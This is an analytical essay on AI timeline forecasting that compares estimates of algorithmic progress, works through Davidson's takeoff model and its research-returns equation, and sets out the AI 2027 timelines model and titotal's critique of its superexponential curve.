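### What experiments find

Researchers can avoid this bias by retraining old designs themselves and choosing how much computation each one gets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The 2025 design cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 compared with the 2019 design, and the 2025 text cut it by a factor of 12. Together, the improvements came to a factor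 of 1.57 a year.

The combined gain over six years is a factor of 15, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12 would give 44. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar overlap. The improvements they tested would have cut compute by a factor of 21.7 if their separate gains multiplied, but cut it by a factor of only 7.9 when combined. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to exaggerate progress.

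Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. In small models, most individual improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Even with generous estimates from other studies for changes they had not tested, the combined gain stayed below a factor of 100. They then tested whether some gains grow with scale by training transformers and LSTMs, the standard type of network for language before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computation typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text, saved another factor of 3.7.

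Together they accounted for a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.1 each year. Those two changes made up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way from their experiments. Anson Ho notes that their LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which they draw their conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they did not test improvements in data or post-training. Patel and Han also worked at a small scale. They expect some design improvements to matter more in larger models and careful text selection to matter less.

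Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago also concluded that the largest gains need scale. Using a small version of GPT-2, they tested three improvements that help at any size, which together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. For improvements that need scale, chiefly the transformer, they found published savings of 10 to 50 times. They classified improvements partly by whether they had appeared only in large models. Davidson objected that researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replied that even a small experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

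If the gains do depend on scale, the formula for the date has a problem, because it treats physical computation and algorithms as separate factors. Two forecasters can agree that algorithms have improved threefold a year and still get different dates. Suppose growth in physical computation slows from 3.6 times a year to 1.9, which is half the former rate in orders of magnitude. A forecaster who thinks algorithmic progress will continue regardless gets 15.9 years for the twelve orders of magnitude. One who thinks 88 per cent of that progress depends on growing computation gets 22 years.

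The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model used for comparison, and it can be rapid and exponential even when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern type of transformer every year with increasing amounts of computation. Its efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as a plainer transformer, so the growth rate by that measure is zero.

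A forecaster who states the requirement in terms of 2020 methods must also measure progress from those methods. They already included the transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM does not count. Excluding that advantage reduces the 3,360-fold gain to about 10-fold, or roughly 1.5 times a year from 2017 to 2023, before any allowance for better data. If the extrapolation is right, a threefold annual rate estimated from 2012 onwards is too high for this purpose, even if the researchers measured it perfectly. Alexander's assessment of Cotra is then also less secure, because he took threefold progress as the actual rate.

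### Progress at the frontier and catching up

Many people who ask about algorithmic progress want to know how soon others will be able to reproduce today's best models with less computation. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this catch-up progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), for each of a series of capability levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less computation than any before them. The lines implied that the computation needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year, with a weighted average of 57 and a median of 16. Scher expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

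A commenter replied that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered, and blamed two inefficient models for the high average. Scher removed both and got an average of 44, with the median still at 16, and the commenter withdrew that part of the criticism. The two then made similar predictions. The commenter expected the computation needed to match one of DeepSeek's 2025 models to fall about thirteenfold in a year, but thought this would overstate real progress because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and let them reason for longer when answering.

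Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3 per cent of the training computation. That 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train BERT. Distillation can reproduce an existing ability with much less computation, but it does not by itself produce the new abilities that AGI forecasts are about.

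*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found a large difference between progress at the frontier and progress in reaching a fixed score with less computation. At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance, and the computation behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Over the same period, the computation needed for a fixed, low score fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Algorithmic improvements shared across the whole industry reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5 times a year.

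Their estimate for the frontier depends heavily on its end point, GPT-4.5, a very large model that was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Their method allows for lasting differences between companies, which removes part of Whitfill's bias, but some remains because a company can still change the size of its training runs as its methods improve.

Even for catch-up progress, the measured rate depends on the performance level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the computation needed for 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, a fall of about 3-fold a year. For 88 per cent accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year. For language models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold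 from 2019 to 2026. This is also catch-up progress, but it averages only 2.5-fold a year.

### How far the estimates move the date

The next table applies the core formula to the central estimates, again assuming a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2020 and physical computation that grows by a factor of 3.6 each year.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly factor | Years to cover 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
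| Patel and Han | Public designs and text, retrained at small scale | 1.57 | 16.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains over an LSTM, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1 | 13.7 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Computation for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Computation for a given capability at the frontier | 6 | 9.0 |
| Anson Ho | Best guess, including later stages of training | 10 | 7.7 |
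| Scher, median | Catching up with existing models | 16 | 6.8 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up with existing models | 57 | 5.2 |

The dates run from 2036 back to 2025, which has already passed, so with this gap a rate of 57 cannot be right for the frontier. Catch-up rates are useful for estimating how soon people could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, because that depends on the compute needed to match an existing model. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year when discussing this question. Copying that range into a forecast of AGI would be a mistake, because the forecast needs the rate of progress at the frontier.

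Without the catch-up rows, the dates still differ by more than eight years. Anson Ho's 80 per cent interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which gives 14 years at the slowest rate and 5.3 at the fastest. He also doubts his central guess of tenfold progress a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. He finds it hard to believe that changes in design alone could achieve this. He thinks better data explains much of the gain, though he is not sure the numbers support that explanation.

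*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that roughly agree, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But one concerns the first stage of training, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the price of running finished models. Their agreement makes it more likely that some kind of progress has been fast, but it is poor evidence that the rate for frontier training is threefold a year rather than twofold or sixfold.

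The disagreement also affects models of whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether this happens, against 24 per cent for all the other inputs combined. To improve measurement, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training computation of models released since 2024, for which outsiders have only uncertain estimates. Experiments at larger scales would also show how much the gains grow with computation.

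Algorithmic progress is therefore best treated as several quantities, which differ in the baseline methods, the scale of the runs, the ability tested and whether some model already has that ability. A few of the extreme estimates are artefacts of a threshold or a handful of models, but the estimates as a whole are not, since controlled experiments also find that newer methods need less computation. The core formula requires the rate of progress at the frontier, measured against the base year's methods at the scale developers will actually reach. No study has measured that directly, so anyone who enters threefold a year is judging which measurement comes closest.

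A Monte Carlo model can put a range around that judgement, but it usually samples algorithmic progress and compute growth independently. If the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, the two will tend to be fast or slow together, and sampling them independently will make both very early and very late dates look less likely than they are.

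## Davidson's takeoff model (2023): research progress as an equation

Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve along a set trend, however many people work on them. Davidson instead treated better algorithms as the output of research, which takes people and computers. AI can gradually take over the people's share of that work, so progress in AI can speed up further progress. His model therefore needs a different coefficient, the amount of improvement that a given increase in research effort produces.

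### The research equation

Davidson borrowed his equation from growth economics, where it describes how research raises productivity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write a version for AI that comes to

**dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ**

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is the amount of research done per year, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further 10 per cent gain takes more work than the last because ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) captures the penalty for parallel work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but raises it only 1.4 times at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

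Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, θ × A^(φ−1) × R^λ. If research input grows steadily, this rate settles where the growing difficulty of new ideas just offsets the growing effort:

**growth of A = r × growth of R, where r = λ ÷ (1 − φ)**

The number r is the returns to research. It gives the number of times algorithms double in efficiency for each doubling of research effort.

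If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, a developer who doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

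The table shows both cases, assuming no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1) and a first doubling that takes one month. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before, and at r = 0.8 it takes 19 per cent more.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.35 months | 6 months | 8 months |
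| 1.0 | 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 25 months | 164 months |

With a coefficient of 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about nine months, so it must break down before then. At 0.8, growth slows, but algorithms still become a thousand times more efficient in about two years. Which side of the threshold the coefficient falls on greatly affects when the twentieth doubling happens, but it matters much less for the first few, whose timing depends mainly on the size of the research workforce AI supplies at the start. Davidson expected the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less, because a developer with enough chips to train AGI could run enough copies to multiply its research labour more than tenfold.

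### What the historical record gives for r

Davidson estimated r by dividing the past growth in algorithmic efficiency by the past growth in research effort. He got 1.25, using his own "shaky estimate" of how fast spending on software research had grown. Like Cotra, he cautiously assumed slower algorithmic progress than most measurements showed. Those measurements had efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter to AGI. He noted that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

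Davidson's model therefore still depended on a poorly known coefficient, which was now r. A doubling every 2.5 years and an r of 1.25 imply that research effort grew by about 25 per cent a year. If algorithms in fact improved threefold a year, r would be about 5 at that rate of effort growth, but it could still be 1.25 if effort grew much faster than Davidson thought. Both readings fit the same record of algorithmic progress, but they imply very different futures once AI does the research.

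Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a figure of about 0.95 for OpenAI, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Whitfill and Wu report that a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that returns above one were possible, though the evidence was imperfect and mixed. These estimates are too close to one to tell from the historical record which row of the table applies.

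### From the equation to a date

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has one such equation for software and another for hardware. For hardware, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar. At every step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and how many tasks AI can do at that level, then feeds this back into research and the wider economy. If AI takes over half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Davidson's best guess was that even unlimited AI labour on its half would raise output only eightfold, because the human half would limit it. Once AI can do about 6 per cent of the economy's tasks, investors "wake up" and spending grows faster.

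Davidson ran 10,000 simulations using Cotra's distribution for the training requirement. The median year in which AI could do all cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than in her model. In a tenth of the runs, AI reached this point before 2030, and in another tenth it had not reached it by 2100. In his best-guess scenario, help from AI accounted for about six years of the shift and faster growth in spending for about two. When he lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to 2034.

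Davidson also varied one input at a time to see which most affected the length of takeoff, the time from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could do them all. The training requirement had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for parallel work and the returns to software research. This ranking depends on the range he allowed for each input, and he set those ranges mostly by his own judgement.

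The effective FLOP gap is the distance between those two levels of AI, measured in effective compute. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 had taken about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons between brain size and intelligence suggested one or two. If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because weak but useful AI arrives and starts helping with research earlier.

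The penalty for parallel work matters most when AI suddenly adds many researchers. A thousandfold increase in research labour speeds progress up 126-fold if λ is 0.7, but only 16-fold if λ is 0.4. Kannegieter, whose review offers five arguments for later dates than Davidson's, thought the penalty should be heavier because rival companies pursue the same goals and repeat each other's work. A commenter replied that AI copies could share what they learn almost instantly and behave more like one researcher. Kannegieter answered that this might work inside a company, but that Microsoft and Google would not merge their AI researchers. Nobody has yet observed research at that scale, and the penalty may be heavier or lighter than evidence from human teams suggests.

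### Whether labour can replace experiments

The derivation of the threshold assumed that AI researchers need only the chips they run on, but in practice they also need computation for experiments. Davidson's model includes this as a possible bottleneck. Its severity depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily labour can replace computation. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so choosing experiments more carefully can make up for running fewer. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers are of little use without extra chips.

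Whitfill and Wu replace R in the research equation with a function of both inputs:

**R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

K is the computation used for research, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computation. The next step is to work out when progress accelerates if AI supplies the labour and the stock of chips stays fixed.

| Labour and computation | Condition for accelerating progress |
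|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Borderline (σ = 1) | r × labour's weight above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | φ above 1 |

The last condition is very demanding because, if φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The borderline case is also stricter than it looks, because the returns are multiplied by labour's weight. The study that put OpenAI's returns at 0.95 gave labour a weight of about 0.67, and the product is 0.64, well below the threshold. With the same weight, Davidson's 1.25 would come to 0.84.

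To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. If computation and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards computation as it became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies did, and the estimate was 2.58. But research on larger models may also need larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computation with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

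Neither estimate is secure. When Whitfill and Wu recalculated the price of computation as a check, the first version gave 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The second version has a deeper problem, because they had no direct data on research computation. They assumed it was a third of training computation at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and once the regression controls for training computation, prices can explain only differences in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has shifted.

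A value of σ slightly below 1 also leaves more room for acceleration than the table suggests. Suppose labour and computation start equal, with equal weights. Unlimited labour can then multiply research input by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is a factor of 2 when σ is 0.5 and about 300 when σ is 0.89. In the second case, shortages of computation would eventually stop the acceleration, but possibly long after AI had passed every milestone forecasters care about.

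Later models have not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human labour and of compute for experiments, training and running AI as separate ways the feedback could weaken. Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop the feedback, so its estimate of the value of better efficiency data applies only when there is enough compute for both.

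### Crox's update of the inputs

In 2025, John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with newer figures. He started from the interactive version, whose best-guess settings put full automation around 2040, and ended with an average of about 2030. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the change to Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone moved the date only to late 2034.

Crox's other change had a larger effect. Drawing on tests of AI systems in research engineering, he estimated that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, though he considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent reasonable. Given Davidson's assumptions about the distance from there to full automation, the 2.5 per cent figure cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP. That change alone brought the date forward to 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. He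 then built three scenarios, whose dates ranged from 2026 to 2035. The central and cautious ones assumed slower growth in computation. The re-run is therefore a weaker test of the algorithmic coefficient than Alexander's account suggests, because a second guessed number accounted for more than half of the change in the date.

To fit threefold annual algorithmic progress into the equation, Crox kept r at 1.25 and let research input grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He could have matched the same history by keeping Davidson's slower input growth and raising r to about 5, but the feedback would have been far stronger.

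Crox's comparison of growth rates differs from the one Alexander published a year later. Crox compared yearly growth in effective compute of about 12x with 2.5x in the original model, while Alexander compared 10.7x with 3.6x. Both higher figures include threefold algorithmic progress. Crox multiplied that by about four, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of past growth in training compute. Alexander multiplied it by 3.6, which also reflects companies' plans.

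The lower figures, Alexander's 3.6 and Crox's 2.5, are harder to reconcile. In the interactive model's default settings, spending on computation for the largest run grows by a factor of 1.9 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.24. Together these give a factor of about 2.4, and slow improvement in chips brings it close to 2.5. Alexander's 3.6 also covers Cotra's forecast, and she expected spending to rise steeply up to 2025, which may explain the difference. But he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical computation, so he may have copied it from the wrong line. If Crox's 2.5 is the right baseline, the forecasters expected physical computation to grow only about twofold a year, and algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall instead of three quarters.

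### If computation drives the algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues take the opposite view from Davidson, assuming that computation for experiments is the only input that limits research. They substitute this computation for R in the research equation, so in the long run algorithms improve r times as fast as it grows. The forecaster therefore no longer enters a separate trend for algorithmic progress.

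They apply this to the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR had found that the horizon for success half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If a 1 per cent rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε per cent, and computation for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, then

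**growth of the time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of computation**

In this equation, 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and r for the better algorithms that more experiments produce. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant because both the horizon and computation had grown at steady rates. They checked this on two families of models, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained versions of different sizes with the same methods. The relation was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale but flattened somewhat at the top. The same data gave an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2x to 37x.

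On this model, if growth in computation halves, so does growth in the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, which imply a slowdown from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, month-long tasks arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability grows from two years to seven. With human researchers back in the equation, halving the growth of computation still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent.

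In this model, growth in computation also drives algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who accepts it cannot draw the two independently in a Monte Carlo simulation. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, r is 0.86. If computation could instead grow anywhere from 1.9-fold to fivefold a year, closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 10.2 to 15.9 years with algorithmic progress held at threefold. The range widens to 9.2 to 23.2 years if algorithmic progress follows computation, with r held at 0.86. Davidson allowed for some of this by making growth in AI investment strongly correlated across areas, though he suspected he had made the correlation too strong.

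MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains depend on scale, which also links the two terms. But Whitfill and colleagues assume this link and do not test it against a model in which labour matters. Their assumption also rules out a runaway in software alone, so the delays they project apply only if no such runaway begins first.

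### Objections to the structure

A critic who read the model's code found that it calculates the computation AI needs for the easiest tasks from the requirement for AGI and the effective FLOP gap, a link few users would notice. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation but keeps the same estimate for a fifth of all tasks, the code cuts the requirement for the easiest 5 per cent about twelvefold. Investors then recognise AI's potential about two and a half years sooner. Raising the requirement for AGI therefore speeds up early automation, solely because of the choice of curve.

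The critic also disputed Davidson's claim that, for a given training requirement, slower takeoff means earlier AGI. In the model, this follows from widening the gap while everything else stays the same. In reality, whatever slows takeoff might also make research tasks harder to automate. When the critic widened the gap, strengthened the bottlenecks, and removed the option of compensating for a smaller training run by letting AI think longer, the model produced a slower takeoff and later AGI.

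Davidson lists many of the model's limits, including that it has no delay between developing AI and using it, and that it assumes abilities improve smoothly. He defends the model by arguing that earlier arguments about an intelligence explosion made no quantitative predictions, whereas his ties each step to a number that others can dispute. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change those numbers and see how the forecast date changes. One commenter on Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

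This defence is strong for the coefficients but weaker for the equations. Crox could show where the growth rates were too low because Davidson had written them down, and someone who thinks that experiments limit research can tighten that bottleneck. The curve that connects computation with automation is also public, but a user can change it only by rewriting the code.

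## The AI 2027 timelines model (2025): when the shape of the curve decides the date

Davidson had to guess how much effective compute AI would need before it could do each share of human work. In March 2025, METR published a trend that seemed to make this guess unnecessary. AI's time horizon had doubled at a steady rate for six years, and a forecaster could extend the line until it reached the tasks that mattered. The forecaster also no longer needed separate growth rates for chips and algorithms, because the horizon's doubling time reflects both.

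The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, used this trend for AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human programmers in early 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out the model behind the date in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does. The definition also requires that the company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast.

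### From 15-minute tasks to a superhuman coder

The simpler of their two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It could complete 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that this time horizon would double every 4.5 months, which is between METR's seven-month trend and the 3.5 months it had measured from 2024 on. They extended the trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, added time for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted a little because companies have better models internally than the ones they sell.

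The last step accounts for AI speeding up research. The model measures the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and assumes that half of that progress comes from algorithms and half from computation. AI can speed up only the algorithmic half. If algorithms advance at three times the 2024 pace, each calendar month therefore covers two of the months required.

| Input | Central value | 80 per cent interval |
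|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Time to reach the required cost and speed | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder, Lifland | 8.5x | 2.5x to 40x |
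| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder, Jurkovic | 5.5x | 2x to 20x |
| Change in doubling time on a non-exponential curve | 10 per cent per doubling | fixed |

Lifland's figure of 1,200 years is so high because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and he thought an AI might need an enormous horizon on them before it could handle a company's actual projects.

The simulation also drew the shape of the curve at random, with fixed odds. Lifland gave 45 per cent to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45 per cent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent to growth in which each doubling takes 10 per cent more. Jurkovic's odds, in the same order, were 50, 40 and 10 per cent.

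### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

On the exponential curve, n doublings take 4.5 × n months. The model counts tasks in working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 250 hours, which is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or about 10 doublings. Lifland's 10 years is 20,000 hours, or about 16.3 doublings.

On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

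**t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)**

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. By then the horizon has doubled infinitely many times. The limit doesn't depend on where the horizon starts or on how high the forecaster sets the threshold.

The table gives the wait from the start of the forecast, before any allowance for cost, speed or AI's help with research.

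| Change in each doubling time | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | none |
| None (exponential) | 45 | 73 | none |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 months |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 months |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 months |

Lifland's central threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference shifts the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 on the superexponential curve. Both men's published medians from this method fell in 2027. Their agreement is weak evidence for that date because they shared a curve on which even a large disagreement about the threshold has little effect.

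Lifland's interval for the threshold runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. Moving from the low end to the high end delays the date by about five years on the exponential curve, but by only 13 months on the superexponential curve. In nearly half of Lifland's simulations, the interval adds very little to the spread of dates, so the forecast allows for less ignorance about the threshold than the interval's width suggests.

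This curve depends on two numbers, the initial doubling time and the 10 per cent by which each successive doubling time shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the first, and their interval moves the limit from 25 months to 90, but they fixed the second.

### titotal's objections

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model and its code in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland and Jurkovic had published no equation for the superexponential curve, so titotal derived one. With their central values it comes to

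**H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)**

where H is the time horizon and t is the number of months since the start. After 45 months the bracket turns negative, and the formula returns complex numbers. That alone does not rule the curve out, as titotal acknowledged, because it could still be a good approximation over a short period. But an unusual curve needs evidence in its favour, and titotal found hardly any.

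A Reddit user had already tested how much the starting point mattered by lowering it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the 36 extra doublings take a long time on the exponential curve. The test therefore discredits the superexponential part of the simulation more than the simulation as a whole. However, the forecast's headline claim that 2027 was among the most likely years depended on that part.

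Lifland and Jurkovic had given several reasons for expecting the curve to bend upwards:

- The horizon had doubled faster since 2024. titotal replied that a few recent points might reflect a one-off gain from training models to act as agents, or a switch to a faster exponential.
- For people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. The 10 per cent rule implies that the later step takes a little over 60 per cent as long. titotal doubted this for language models, which can learn short tasks from countless tutorials but have few examples of year-long projects.
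- Companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way: if old models waited longer for release, part of the apparent speed-up comes from shorter waits. Lifland accepted the correction.

The data could not settle the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 8.4 per cent less time than the last, and the horizon reaches infinity by 2030. The other curve also grows faster than an exponential, but its horizon is only a few months at that date. titotal then drew six curves that could each be defended, depending on which data points one trusts. Five of them put the arrival of the superhuman coder between mid-2026 and 2035, while the sixth levels off and never reaches that point.

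The code for AI's help with research also contained a mistake. When titotal ran it backwards, it showed AI slowing research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its normal speed. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed that AI contributes, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5 in his central case, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, algorithms therefore advanced 3.06 times as fast as they would without AI, instead of the 1.87 times he intended. With his central values, and ignoring a slowdown that the model assumes from 2029, AI's help roughly halves the wait for a superhuman coder in the faulty version and shortens it by about a third in the intended one.

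Lifland preferred the second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with the estimated date when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds the time needed to gain the abilities such an AI would still lack, such as working with very large codebases or following vague instructions. Lifland's median with this method was 2028, and a group of professional forecasters who used it got 2032. titotal found that the simulation never used the curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores, and instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had supplied by judgement. This method depends less on the superexponential curve, because fewer doublings remain after RE-Bench, but it relies instead on a series of guesses about future systems that nobody can check yet.

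### Why the forecasters kept the curve

Lifland and his colleagues published a full reply in December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They accepted that their original case for the curve was underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45 per cent.

The main argument for superexponential growth in the AI 2027 timelines model starts from the definition of a time horizon. A task's length is the time it takes a person, so an AI that can do everything human experts do, with at least 80 per cent success, has an infinite 80 per cent horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because an exponential curve stays finite at any finite amount of compute. METR had made the same point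 in its original paper.

Their second argument is that the skills needed for long projects carry over from one to another. A two-minute task depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while a two-year project depends on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Once AI has those skills, the next doubling should need less additional progress.

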